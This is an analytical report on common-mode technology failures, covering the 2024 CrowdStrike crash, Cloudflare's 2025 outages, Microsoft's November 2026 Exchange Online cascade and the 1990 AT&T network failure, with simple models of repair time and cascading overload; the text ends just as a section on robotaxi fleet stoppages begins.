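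The sample was 2,232 hospitals in organisations that use Epic, a common system for electronic health records. Every three hours, the researchers sent probes to the addresses they had linked to each hospital and counted the replies. They recorded a disruption when the count differed by at least two standard deviations from its average for the previous two weeks. They also sent requests, about as often, to the addresses hospitals use to share health records in the standard FHIR format, and recorded a disruption when they got no answer.

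These scans detected disruptions at 759 hospitals, or 34% of the sample. In the address scans, 58% of recoveries took less than six hours and about 8% took more than 48. By comparison, *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* gives an average disruption of more than 24 days for hospitals that must switch to manual procedures after a successful cyberattack. The CrowdStrike outage disrupted each hospital less than a typical attack does, but it affected hundreds of them on the same morning.

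Four researchers then tried to work out what 1,098 services that had stopped responding were for, by visiting their web pages, searching for them or reading the pages' source code. They judged that 239 directly concerned patients, including systems for viewing scans, monitoring unborn babies and reading ambulance crews' notes. Another 169 helped run the hospitals, such as staff rotas, and 58 supported research. The rest were irrelevant, like donation pages, or impossible to identify. Some of the 239 were not urgent, such as websites where patients book appointments or read advice for expectant mothers.

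The study has no data on what happened to patients. A system that stopped responding to the scans may still have worked inside the hospital, and the researchers did not check with the hospitals. Earlier work has linked computer downtime to more medical errors, so some harm is plausible, but the scans cannot show how many patients were injured. They could also have missed many affected systems, because they were worse at detecting services in the cloud or behind firewalls and would not normally detect an ordinary desktop computer on a ward.

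A CrowdStrike spokesperson called the study "junk science" in a statement to Becker's Hospital Review (*CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*), saying that the researchers had not checked whether the systems ran Windows or had CrowdStrike installed. The company also said they had ignored an unrelated outage of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, at around the same time.

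The objection has some merit, though the insult is undeserved. About six record-sharing addresses went silent on an average day in the two weeks before the outage, compared with 128 on 19 July, so something plainly went wrong that day. But timing alone can't distinguish failures caused by CrowdStrike's update from those caused by the Azure outage. The address scans, which found most of the 759 hospitals, are harder to judge because the paper doesn't report how many hospitals they flag on an ordinary day. The two methods also agreed on only 93 hospitals, when about 74 would overlap by chance if both covered the whole sample. They may have picked up different kinds of equipment, but this overlap is weak confirmation. The figure of 759 is best read as the number of hospitals with an unusual disruption that day, many of them probably because of CrowdStrike.

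### Repairing computers one at a time

If all went well, a technician could repair a computer in a few minutes by starting it in a recovery mode, deleting the bad file and restarting. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* described the fix as almost too simple, but staff had to apply it to each computer by hand unless they could find a way to automate it. They could not repair a great many of the computers remotely. Tully and colleagues write that this was true of all of them, which is too sweeping, since some computers downloaded the corrected file between crashes.

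Disk encryption slowed recovery. Many organisations use BitLocker, a Windows feature that scrambles a disk so that a thief can't read a stolen laptop. A technician who starts an encrypted computer in recovery mode must also type in a 48-digit key, different for every machine, to get access to the disk. Companies often keep these keys on a server. If that server also ran Windows and Falcon, it could have crashed too, and staff would then have had to repair it before they could look up the other keys. TechTarget reported a possible workaround for BitLocker within days, but by then many technicians had already spent a long time typing in keys.

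The length of such an outage follows from simple arithmetic. If a company has *n* crashed computers and *m* technicians, and each repair takes *t* hours, the last computer comes back after *nt/m* hours of work. For a company with 10,000 crashed computers:

| Time per repair | With 50 technicians | With 200 technicians |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 17 hours | 4 hours |
| 15 minutes | 50 hours | 12.5 hours |
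| 30 minutes | 100 hours | 25 hours |

Fifty hours of work takes a little over four days if technicians work twelve-hour shifts. The repair can take longer than the formula predicts. Fifty technicians who need 15 minutes per computer can repair 200 an hour. But if they have to phone a help desk for each computer's recovery key, and the help desk can read out only 100 keys an hour, the job takes 100 hours, and hiring more technicians won't shorten it.

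Few companies would have had even fifty technicians to spare, because they hire for their usual workload. If each of the 10,000 computers normally needs a visit once every two years, that is about 14 visits a day. At 15 minutes per repair, one person can do them in three and a half hours. The faulty update created two years' worth of visits overnight, because all 10,000 computers needed repair at once.

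The formula depends on the number of computers per technician, *n/m*, so a crash of 8.5 million computers around the world need not last longer than a crash at one company. Each organisation can repair its own computers at the same time as the others. Recovery can take longer when organisations share technicians. A contractor who looks after forty small firms can manage when one firm's computers crash, but on 19 July all the firms that used Falcon would have called at once.

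Recovery time also depends on which computers technicians repair first. If 500 of the 10,000 run the services that everyone else depends on, fifty technicians can have those working in two and a half hours and leave the office laptops until Monday. This may explain why most of the hospital services in the San Diego study came back within six hours, although Fortune (2024) quoted experts who expected repairs to take days or weeks. Parametrix found that industries relying on physical computers took longer to recover than those using cloud systems. One likely reason is that an administrator can often repair many virtual machines from one desk.

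Repairing all 8.5 million computers by hand, at 15 minutes each, would have taken about 2.1 million hours, or more than a thousand people working for a year. The real total was lower because some computers recovered without help and staff automated other repairs. CrowdStrike said that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the crash. The remaining 1% would be at least 85,000 computers, though some would have been off on any day for ordinary reasons. The 99% figure is also a poor measure of when normal service returned, because it counts a spare laptop and an airline's server as one sensor each.

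### Why Delta took five days

Restoring Delta Air Lines' computers was not enough to restore its flights. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and delayed more than 10,000 others, according to Travel Weekly's *DOT ends inquiry of CrowdStrike crash that plagued Delta*. *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the disruption affected 1.3 million customers. United, which the same update hit on the same morning, cancelled about 1,500 flights, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026).

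Much of the difference seems to have come from Delta's crew-tracking system. Fortune compared Delta's disruption with Southwest Airlines' operational collapse in December 2022, which began with a winter storm and continued long after the weather cleared because of problems with crew-scheduling software.

Crew-scheduling software has to track where every pilot and flight attendant is, how many hours each may still legally work, and which aircraft each can operate. When an airline cancels a few dozen flights, the software and its staff can find replacements. When it cancels thousands, crews are in the wrong cities, some have run out of hours waiting at a gate, and the records no longer match where people are. Each cancellation strands another crew that was due to fly somewhere else. If changes arrive at 300 an hour and the airline can handle only 250, the backlog keeps growing even though every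 computer works. The airline may then have to cancel a flight for which it has an aircraft and a rested crew, because it can't match the two in time.

Public accounts give few details of what went wrong inside Delta's system, so this explanation is partly inferred from how such systems work. If it is right, CrowdStrike's corrected file could stop the common-mode failure, which lasted hours, but not the days-long cascade it set off.

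Delta puts its loss at more than $500 million in lost revenue and extra expenses, or about $70,000 for each cancelled flight. That total is well over half the loss Parametrix estimated for all six Fortune 500 airlines together.

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024, claiming the company had "forced untested and faulty updates to its customers" (ASIS International, *Delta Air Lines Launches Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike Over July Outage*). A lawyer for CrowdStrike had said that summer that other airlines recovered much faster and that Delta was misleading people about its own response (ABC News, *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech outage that canceled flights*). CrowdStrike has since sued Delta.

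Both companies have a point. Delta would have had a normal Friday without the faulty file, and it might have had only a bad weekend, like United's, if its crew system had been sturdier. It is hard to say who should pay for the part of the loss that required both failures. CrowdStrike can fairly say that it had no control over how Delta tracked its crews. But a supplier that can crash thousands of customers' computers in an hour should expect a few of those customers to have fragile systems.

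The court has not ruled on that question. On 16 May 2025 the judge dismissed some of Delta's claims and let others go ahead. According to CrowdStrike's quarterly report for February to April 2026, the two sides were still collecting evidence. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution described both companies' suits as pending in June 2026.

Courts have mostly sided with CrowdStrike in other cases. A federal court dismissed a suit by airline passengers in June 2025, and an appeals court upheld that decision on 20 May 2026. A shareholders' suit ended in January 2026 when the judge dismissed it and the shareholders did not appeal. Passengers' suits against Delta were still pending in June.

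The US Department of Transportation also investigated Delta, partly to find out why it took longer to recover than its rivals. It closed the case without a penalty in November 2025, and the decision became public the following June. Its statement covered refunds, baggage and help for passengers with disabilities, but not the reason for the slow recovery. The most detailed account of what happened to the crew system may have to come from evidence in Delta's lawsuit, if the companies don't settle first.

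## Cloudflare's bot detector and the web outage of November 2025

On 18 November 2025 a settings file for a machine-learning model stopped much of the traffic passing through Cloudflare, whose network supports roughly one in five websites, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Here’s why you couldn’t reach some popular websites on Tuesday morning*. Users of X, ChatGPT and Canva saw error pages, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority also reported problems. The model estimated whether each request for a web page came from a person or a program. The software that read the file crashed because the file was too long, not because the model's estimates were wrong.

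### What the detector does

When someone visits a website that uses Cloudflare, their request goes first to one of Cloudflare's data centres, which sends back a stored copy of the page or fetches it from the website's own server. This makes pages load faster and lets Cloudflare stop attacks, such as floods of traffic meant to knock a site offline, before they reach the website's server. Inside the data centre, each request passes through a program called the core proxy, which runs a series of modules that apply the website owner's settings and security rules.

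One of these modules is Bot Management. Its model gives every request a bot score, and a low score means the request is probably automated. Some customers block low-scoring requests, and others don't use the score in their rules.

The model makes its prediction from *features*, which are individual traits of a request, and a feature file lists the ones it uses. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to every server, because bot operators change their tactics quickly. CrowdStrike gave much the same reason for sending out its detection rules so fast.

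### Duplicate rows and a limit of 200

Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed post-mortem on the day of the outage. The feature file came from a query to a database that spreads its data over many machines. Users normally query combined tables in a section called "default", while the data is stored in underlying tables in another section, "r0". The query asked for the name of every column in the features table but did not specify a section. This had never mattered because the results had always included only columns from "default".

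At 11:05 UTC Cloudflare changed the database's permissions so that users could also see the underlying tables. It wanted to apply limits to each user separately, so that one user's bad query couldn't disrupt the others. But the query for the feature file now returned columns from both sections, which filled the file with duplicates.

The bot module reserved memory in advance for at most 200 features. It normally used about 60, but the new file had more than 200. Cloudflare's numbers don't quite fit together. The company says the file doubled in size, and elsewhere that it more than doubled, but 60 features would have to more than triple to pass the limit. The post-mortem doesn't include the number of rows.

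Unlike CrowdStrike's sensor, Cloudflare's proxy checked its input. The module checked the length of the file and correctly returned an error, but nobody had decided what the proxy should do if a file failed the check. The code that received the error called `unwrap`, an instruction in the programming language Rust that extracts the result of an operation and crashes if the result is an error. Programmers tend to use it where they don't expect an error. The proxy crashed, and visitors got an error page.

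### Why engineers suspected an attack

Cloudflare was changing the database permissions gradually, one part of the system at a time, as good practice recommends. Every five minutes the query ran on some part of the database, and it produced a bad file only if that part already had the new permissions. Unlike the permissions change, each file went to the whole network at once, so the whole network failed, recovered when a good file arrived, and failed again when another bad one did.

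Internal errors don't usually come and go like this, so engineers wondered whether they were seeing another attack by Aisuru, which had caused several recent floods of traffic. Then, by coincidence, Cloudflare's status page went down as well. Because the page runs entirely on other companies' equipment, some of the team thought an attacker might be targeting both it and Cloudflare's own systems.

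| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Cloudflare changes the database permissions |
| 11:20 or 11:28 | Errors begin (the post-mortem gives both times) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers route two important services around the failing proxy |
| 13:37 | They concentrate on restoring an older feature file |
| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files |
| 14:30 | Most traffic flows again |
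| 17:06 | The last services recover |

ThousandEyes (2025), Cisco's network-monitoring service, saw the errors from about 11:30 and also linked them to the bot module. Cloudflare later said the outage lasted about two hours and ten minutes, but its own timeline implies at least three hours.

The engineers took about two hours to identify the file as the trigger, and less than another hour to get most traffic moving. Unlike the companies whose Windows computers crashed in 2024, Cloudflare could still reach its machines remotely, so it sent them all an older version of the file and forced the proxy to restart without anyone having to visit a server.

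Several other Cloudflare services failed because they relied on the same proxy. These included Workers KV, a data store that many of the company's other products use, and Access, which checks the identity of people logging in to their employers' internal applications. Most people who weren't already logged in could not get past Access until 13:05. Turnstile, a test that distinguishes people from bots, didn't load either. Cloudflare used Turnstile on the login page of its own dashboard, so most customers could not log in to change their settings.

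Some organisations bypassed Cloudflare during the outage and so lost its protection against attacks. Krebs on Security (2025) published a list of questions for them to ask afterwards, including who had approved the emergency changes, whether anyone planned to undo them, and what fallback they intended to use next time.

### A minor component in a required path

The bot score was a small part of what Cloudflare did with a request. A wrong score for one visitor might have let a bot into a website or turned a person away. But on the newer version of the proxy, a request that went through the bot module could not continue if the module failed. The worst harm the detector could cause therefore depended mostly on its position in the path of the traffic, rather than on what it could decide.

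Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy to a new one with a different design, and the same bad file reached both. The new proxy returned errors. The old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, which affected only customers who had chosen to rely on the model's scores. Those who used the scores to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real people, which for some websites may have been nearly as bad as an outage.

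The importance of a component is a poor guide to the damage it can do. If a request has to pass through *n* modules that fail independently, and each works a fraction *a* of the time, the request succeeds a fraction *aⁿ* of the time. With twenty modules that each work 99.99% of the time, requests succeed about 99.8% of the time. That amounts to some 17 hours of failure a year, compared with less than one hour for a single module. A module's usefulness doesn't affect this result, but a module doesn't count toward *n* if the proxy can carry on without it.

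Engineers call this *failing open*, as opposed to *failing closed*, where a failure blocks everything. Cloudflare has since written that probably no customer would have been affected if either the code that read the file had fallen back on safe default values or the proxy had let requests through without a proper score.

Failing open isn't always right. If Access had done so, strangers could have gotten into companies' internal systems. It failed closed in November, and nobody got in without a successful login. Failing open carries some risk even for a bot detector, because an attacker who found a way to crash it could then send unlimited bots. But for most websites, a few hours of unfiltered bots would do much less harm than a few hours without visitors.

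### The second outage, on 5 December

Cloudflare failed again less than three weeks later, while trying to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Its firewall holds part of each request in memory to look for attacks, and engineers were raising the maximum from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte (Cloudflare, 2025). During the gradual rollout, they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned the tool off, since it had no effect on customers' traffic.

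They did this with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a rule that causes problems. The command went through a configuration system that reaches every server within seconds, with no staged release. Engineers had used the kill switch many times before, but never on a rule that runs another set of rules. The old proxy correctly skipped the inner rules, but a defect that had been there for years made it look for their results, which did not exist, and return an error.

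The outage lasted from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC and affected websites that were on the old proxy and used Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules. These websites accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The new proxy handled the same command without trouble.

The new proxy did worse in November and the old one did worse in December. Cloudflare was running both only because it was partway through replacing the old one, but having two different programs do the same job limited the damage both times. It will lose that protection when the migration is complete.

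Cloudflare's list of repairs after the November outage included "more global kill switches", which would have helped during that outage by letting engineers turn off the bot module. But an emergency control has to reach every server quickly, so any defect in what it does will reach them just as quickly.

### The "Fail Small" programme

After November, Cloudflare had promised changes that it believed would have helped in December, but it hadn't finished them. It now stopped all other changes to its network and gave this work top priority. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), published on 19 December, describes the plan and the gap it was meant to close. New versions of Cloudflare's software went first to its own employees, then to a growing share of customers, starting with non-paying ones, and the system could reverse a bad release automatically. Configuration changes had none of these safeguards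 and reached 90% of servers within seconds.

Cloudflare planned to finish by the end of March 2026 and announced on 1 May, in *Code Orange* (2026), that it had finished. A new system, Snapstone, releases configuration changes in stages, monitors their effects and reverses them if something goes wrong. If a server can't read a new file, it keeps using the last good one, and if it has no good file, it fails open or closed, depending on the service. Cloudflare says a bad bot file like November's would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it.

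Engineers also had trouble getting into their own tools during the outages, because Cloudflare protects those tools with its own products. The company has created backup ways to log in to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in a drill on 7 April. AI reviewers now check all new code against written rules, one of which bans `unwrap` outside tests and build scripts.

These changes should make a repeat of either outage much less likely. However, Cloudflare says only that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer go out instantly, so some may still do so.

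### What 2026 has tested so far

The programme itself caused an outage on 20 February 2026, before it was finished. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that Cloudflare was automating a risky manual task, the removal of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted it to handle. An automated job was meant to request only the addresses awaiting deletion, but it left the setting that selects them blank. The server treated the request as one for all the addresses, and the job began deleting them.

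Over 50 minutes the job withdrew about 1,100 blocks of addresses, a quarter of all the blocks that customers had brought to Cloudflare, and many of the services using them became unreachable. An engineer then noticed the job and stopped it. At that pace it would have taken more than three hours to withdraw every block, which gave people time to act. But this was not a success for the new safeguards, because a person had to stop the job and the system for quick reversal wasn't in use yet. Full recovery took until 23:03 UTC, about five hours after the trouble began.

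Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, thought the outage was unlucky but in one respect unavoidable, because a company that knows about a risk remains exposed to it until the fix is ready.

Since then, Cloudflare seems to have had no comparable failure of its own making. As of late October 2026, its public list of outage articles showed no post-mortem for one of its own outages after February. A major incident on 23 October slowed traffic in North America for almost three hours, but APIStatus.watch's *Cloudflare outage on Oct 23, 2026* (2026) reproduces status updates that attribute it to an outside connectivity provider. Pingoru's *Cloudflare Outage History* (2026) counts hundreds of smaller incidents since April. The latest were mostly minor, and confined to one region or product.

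Six months without an outage on the scale of November's is very weak evidence that the new programme works. Cloudflare had gone more than six years without one before November. If such outages happen on average once every six years, the chance of avoiding one in any given half-year is over 90% even without the programme.

The record for medium-sized outages is more encouraging. Cloudflare published post-mortems for at least seven failures of its services between March 2025 and February 2026, so eight months without another is unusual, although the company chooses which incidents to write about. A count of the faulty configuration changes that Snapstone has caught and reversed would be better evidence, but the announcement in May did not include one.

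## Microsoft's email outage of November 2026: a defect that spread through failover

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's gateway servers began to lock up. For most of a day, many users of Exchange Online, the email and calendar service in the Microsoft 365 office suite, couldn't reach their mailboxes. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that the outage hit 74 countries. The servers had been running the same faulty update since the summer, until an unusual load exposed the fault. In the CrowdStrike outage and Cloudflare's outage of November 2025, by contrast, the machines failed soon after receiving a new file.

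Microsoft gave customers a preliminary report on 15 November, and one of its executives, Charles Lamanna, publicly posted a shorter version the next day. The final *Post Incident Report* (2026) is dated 20 November. The preliminary and final reports both name a software defect as the main cause, but they describe the circumstances differently.

### What the gateway servers do

When someone opens Outlook, their computer or phone connects to a gateway server, which passes the request to the server that stores their mailbox. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* lists the routes that failed for most users, including the desktop program, the web version, the phone apps and the interfaces that other software uses to read mail. The mailboxes were intact, but almost nobody could get to them.

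According to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), Microsoft 365 has two gateway systems, described in the preliminary report as "independent and heterogenous". Unlike NATS in 2023, Microsoft therefore had a backup with different software. The chat and meeting app Teams and the file-storage services OneDrive and SharePoint could use either gateway. Exchange Online, the service that most needed the backup, could use only the primary one.

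The final report lists more than a dozen affected services, from Teams and the AI assistant Copilot to Universal Print, which sends documents to office printers. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), which uses traffic data from many broadband providers, found that Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive traffic kept to its normal daily pattern while Exchange traffic collapsed. Both can be right because some features of these services depend on Exchange. Teams, for example, keeps users' meetings in their Exchange calendars, so someone could be on a working video call but unable to look up their next meeting.

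### The July update

In July Microsoft updated the gateway servers to fix an earlier problem. The update contained a latent defect in an internal Windows process. According to the final report, the defect was specific to a configuration used by Exchange Online, so ordinary Windows computers didn't have it.

The defect involved a *lock*, which lets only one task at a time use a shared resource while the others wait. Tasks that keep competing for the same lock cause *lock contention*, which could use up a gateway server's processor and memory until the server stopped responding.

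Contention gets worse on machines with more processor cores, because more tasks run at the same time. In an invented example, each core needs the lock for 2% of its time when fully busy. On a 16-core machine, the cores together need the lock 32% of the time, and tasks seldom wait long. On a 64-core machine, they would need it 128% of the time, which is more than is available, so a queue forms and keeps growing as long as the load lasts. At half load, the 64-core machine needs the lock only 64% of the time and runs without trouble. A server like this could therefore pass its tests, work well for months and then freeze on a busy day.

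Microsoft had run its load tests on older machines with fewer cores, where the defect was less likely to appear. It then released the update gradually. According to the preliminary report, the update "went through safe deployment and saturated globally over several weeks" with no sign of trouble, and ran worldwide for more than three months without any impact.

Microsoft released the update in stages, which CrowdStrike had failed to do with its July 2024 file, and still installed the defect everywhere. A staged release catches faults that appear while the release is under way. If the conditions that expose a defect occur together on one day a year, on average, a four-week rollout has only about a 7% chance of including such a day. Even then, the defect will appear only if the updated servers are among those under strain. A slower rollout helps only a little, because it would have to last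 more than eight months to have an even chance of including such a day.

### Three conditions on one day

About fifteen hours before the outage, a separate problem in Teams made it fail over from the second gateway system to the primary one. The failover happened in the American evening, when offices were closed, so the full load did not arrive until the next working day. The extra traffic still made lock contention more likely, and isolated servers began to fail in some regions.

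Nearly 14% of the primary gateway's capacity was also out of service, so each remaining server had to carry about 16% more load than usual. The preliminary report attributed this to an unrelated issue from the previous day, while the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. The maintenance may have addressed that issue, but the difference in wording matters for prevention because a company can often postpone maintenance or finish it before the busiest hours.

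*Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) describes Lamanna's statement, which named "three main factors": the defect, the extra traffic from Teams and the missing capacity. The final report treats the defect as the underlying cause and lists peak North American traffic as the third condition that triggered it. Microsoft says the gateways would normally have coped with all three conditions at once. That seems plausible, since large networks need to survive a busy day with some servers missing, but it also means Microsoft was relying on spare capacity that the defect had taken away.

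### A cascade among ten servers

A small model shows how this happens. Ten identical servers share 900 units of traffic, so each carries 90. Their designers meant each server to carry up to 150, but a latent defect makes it lock up at anything above 95. While all ten are working, the defect has no effect. Then one server fails, and failover divides its traffic among the others:

| Servers still working | Load on each |
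|---|---|
| 10 | 90 |
| 9 | 100 |
| 8 | 112.5 |
| 7 | 129 |
| 6 | 150 |
| 5 | 180 |
| 4 | 225 |
| 3 | 300 |
| 2 | 450 |
| 1 | 900 |

The load goes over the limit at the first step and then only rises, so the failures continue until no servers are left, regardless of why the first one failed.

In general, if N servers share a total load L and each fails above a limit c, the fleet can lose k servers and keep working as long as

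L/(N − k) ≤ c, or k ≤ N − L/c.

The ten servers could lose four at the intended limit of 150 but none at the defective limit of 95, where N − L/c is about 0.5. An engineer watching the servers while all ten were healthy would have seen nothing wrong.

The model can also explain why the failure needed three conditions at once. Suppose an eleventh server is away for maintenance, and 100 of the 900 units are Teams traffic. If the eleventh server had been running, a single failure would have left ten servers with 90 units each. If Teams had stayed on its usual gateway, nine servers would have had about 89 units each. Outside peak hours, with a total of perhaps 700 units, nine servers would have had about 78 each. The servers would have survived in all three cases.

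Now suppose only some of the servers have the defect, and the healthy ones can carry 150 units each. If two of the ten are defective and one of them locks up, the other soon follows, but the remaining eight have 112.5 units each and the cascade stops. With four defective servers, the last six carry exactly 150 each, which is their limit, and keep running. With five, the healthy servers would each get 180, so they fail too, even though their software has no defect. Backup servers with different software help only if they have enough capacity for the load they receive.

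Variety doesn't help in itself, either. An old server with a limit of 80 would fail at the ordinary load of 90, before any of the others, and could start the cascade. The healthy servers help because they can carry more load, and a uniform fleet with a limit of 150 would be safer than any of the mixtures.

This suggests another weakness of staged releases. While fewer than half the servers in the model have the update, the others can absorb the traffic from any that lock up, and users notice nothing. A careful engineer might still investigate a server that locks up, but the collapse itself can't happen during the early stages, when a staged release is supposed to reveal problems.

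The nine servers left after the first failure can safely carry 855 units between them. If they turned away the other 45, they could keep serving 95% of the traffic. In the model, they try to serve all of it, and as a result none of it gets served.

### How the failure spread

Microsoft's servers behaved much like those in the model. When one stopped responding, the network's traffic management moved its users to working servers with the same defect. The preliminary report says that more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive at the worst point, less than two hours after the trouble became serious. Infoblox's measurements from outside Microsoft's network fit this well, showing total Exchange traffic down 84% an hour after it began to collapse.

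The automatic checks that remove failed servers may have contributed to the outage. Panayot Kalinov, a software developer quoted in *Microsoft’s outage started with a fix* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), says that such checks can't always distinguish a dead server from a slow one. A slow server still does some work, so removing it gives all its traffic to the others, which then slow down too.

Infoblox saw traffic fall first in Santiago and Chicago, at about 17:33 UTC, and in most of the United States and Canada within eight minutes. London, Brazil and India followed by 17:52. Thirty-two locations eventually went offline, and half of them had lost more than half their normal traffic by 17:49. The local overload spread worldwide in about 20 minutes without anyone sending out a new file.

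Microsoft divides its network into partitions to keep a failure in one region from spreading to others. The preliminary report says the partitions "did not stop the cascading failure" because of a separate issue. The servers in India failed when it was almost midnight there, so the cause was probably traffic from elsewhere rather than local demand. If the partitions had worked, much of Europe and Asia might have kept its email.

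### Why recovery took most of a day

The times below combine Microsoft's account with Infoblox's measurements:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 16:20 | Engineers receive a high-priority alert about Exchange Online |
| 17:33 to 17:52 | Exchange traffic collapses across several continents |
| 19:20 | Engineers have established that servers are missing, and that overall traffic has not risen |
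| 22:00 | Restarts and attempts to bypass faulty components have not worked |
| 13 November, 11:20 | Exchange traffic starts to return in many places |
| 16:10 | Microsoft's official end of the impact |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

Microsoft's official duration for the outage is 23 hours and 50 minutes. Infoblox counts almost 18 hours, measured from the collapse to when traffic began to return. Tony Redmond, who writes guides for Microsoft 365 administrators, recounts in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* that he also lost email for nearly 18 hours. The durations differ mostly because they are defined differently, so a comparison with other outages needs to use the same definition for all of them.

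Diagnosis accounted for part of the delay. The surviving servers were overloaded, which also happens when demand surges, and engineers took three hours from the first alert to establish that the problem was the number of missing servers.

They then had no quick way to remove the defect. After a bad release, engineers usually reinstall the previous version or turn off the new code with a switch called a feature flag. Cloudflare recovered most of its traffic in November 2025 by reloading an older file. But Lamanna wrote that Microsoft's usual methods couldn't quickly undo a change from several months earlier. Jules Duvivier, a security engineer, told Stokel-Walker that there was "nothing to roll back". Nothing had changed that day, and the update had looked safe for months. Returning the servers to their state in June would probably have removed many later changes that other software now needed.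 The engineers had to write a new update, which restored only the affected part of Windows to its earlier behaviour.

Restarting the servers did not help for long. According to the preliminary report, servers returning to service became unresponsive again as soon as they received traffic. Outlook and phone apps automatically try again when they can't connect, and Infoblox found that connection attempts rose to as much as 68% above normal for the time of day, while responses from Microsoft fell to about 73% below normal. At the peak of the retries, there were about six times as many attempts for each response as usual.

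In the ten-server model, a 68% increase raises the load from 900 units to 1,512. With a limit of 95, it would take 16 servers to carry that, and there are only ten. Even if engineers restarted all of them at the same instant, they would all lock up again. Restarting them one at a time is worse, since the first one back would face the whole queue alone. (A connection attempt isn't the same as a unit of load, so the comparison is rough.)

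Researchers call this a *metastable failure*, one that continues after its original cause has disappeared because it sustains itself. Teams had moved off the failing gateway, and the American peak ended within hours, but Exchange Online still did not recover. Connection attempts fell overnight, and Tokyo, Sydney and Pune partially recovered, but most locations stayed down. Microsoft's automated recovery was not designed to handle most of the servers being unresponsive at once.

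The queue of users also affected how Microsoft could release the repair. Normal practice would be to update a few servers first and watch them, but those servers would have received far more traffic than they could handle, and their failure might have looked like a fault in the repair. Microsoft therefore updated large groups of servers at a time, in some cases more than half a region. When service started to return at about 11:20 UTC, connection attempts jumped again as waiting devices reconnected, but this time enough servers stayed up.

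The final report discloses some harm that the preliminary one did not, according to a summary by the news site Neowin reproduced in Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). Microsoft eventually delivered all the delayed messages for its business customers and found none permanently lost. Some messages to personal accounts that had been inactive for more than 30 days expired, and their senders received delivery-failure notices. The outage also delayed a security feature that removes malicious emails after they arrive, so some may have stayed in inboxes longer. The first notice to customers went out about 20 minutes after the widespread trouble began.

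### The AT&T failure of January 1990

A telephone network had failed in a similar way almost 37 years earlier. At 2:25 pm on Monday 15 January 1990, red warning signals began to spread across the screens in AT&T's operations centre in Bedminster, New Jersey. For nine hours, almost half the calls attempted on the company's long-distance network failed, according to *All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995).

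The network had 114 large computers, called 4ESS switches, which directed calls between cities. Telephone World's *The Crash of the AT&T Network in 1990*, which reprints a trade magazine's report from the time, traces the fault to new software that AT&T had loaded into all of them in mid-December. The software had run for about a month without a noticeable failure.

The outage began when a switch in New York detected a minor problem and reset itself, a routine procedure that took a few seconds. It signaled the other switches to stop sending it calls, reset, and then began sending out the calls that had been waiting. When another switch received the first of these, it began updating its records to mark New York as working again. If a second message from New York arrived within about a hundredth of a second, before the update was complete, the defect let the new message overwrite data that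 the receiving switch needed. That switch detected the damage and reset itself too. When it recovered a few seconds later, it sent out its own waiting calls and knocked out other switches in the same way.

Each switch had a backup processor for such cases, but the backup ran the same program and could fail on the next pair of messages. *Ghost in The Machine* (1990), an article written within two weeks of the failure, describes dozens of backup computers taking over and then showing the same symptoms.

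Each AT&T switch was down only briefly at a time. Day in Tech History's *January 15, 1990* reports that the switches restarted every six seconds. But every recovery could cause more failures, so the network as a whole stayed down for hours. AT&T's switches caused further failures as they came back, whereas Microsoft's failed servers added to the load on those still running.

Such an outage grows if each recovering switch knocks out more than one other switch on average, and dies away if it knocks out fewer. A recovering switch could send calls to 113 others. If each of those had a 2% chance of receiving two messages too close together, the recovering switch would knock out about 2.3 of them on average. Halving the number of messages would cut that chance to roughly a quarter, because it takes two messages to make a pair, and the average would fall to about 0.6. The 2% is only an illustration,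 but AT&T's engineers finally stabilised the network by reducing the number of messages on it. The same reasoning may explain the quiet month before the failure, since a switch that reset at a less busy time would probably have knocked out few others or none.

AT&T's customers could still make long-distance calls through a rival company by dialling an access number first, a fallback that Exchange Online's customers mostly lacked. *AT&T Reaches Out to Public and Apologizes for Breakdown* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reports that AT&T's operators at first refused to give out these numbers, which its chairman, Robert Allen, admitted had made things worse. Later that day the operators were told to offer them. A business that uses Microsoft for email can't switch providers so easily, because its old messages and staff accounts are on Microsoft's servers. During the outage it could telephone people,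 or use Teams where Teams still worked, but customers writing to its usual addresses would have had to wait.

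## Robotaxi fleets that stop or err together

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis, or *robotaxis*, from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China, and couldn't move. A robotaxi's software only drives the car, so it counts as a narrow system. Unlike a failed mail server, though, a failed robotaxi can block a road.

Each car has its own sensors, brakes, battery and onboard computer. If mud covers a camera or a tyre bursts, only that car stops. These failures are independent, so a taxi company can plan for them much as it would with human drivers.

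Every car of a given generation runs the same driving software, so any defect in it is present in all of them. The cars also use the same maps and the same limits on where and in what weather they may drive, and the company can change these remotely. They all depend on a mobile network to reach the company's servers. When the software has low confidence in what to do, it can send a question to *remote assistance*, a team shared by all the cars, whose members look at the situation and reply.

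### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

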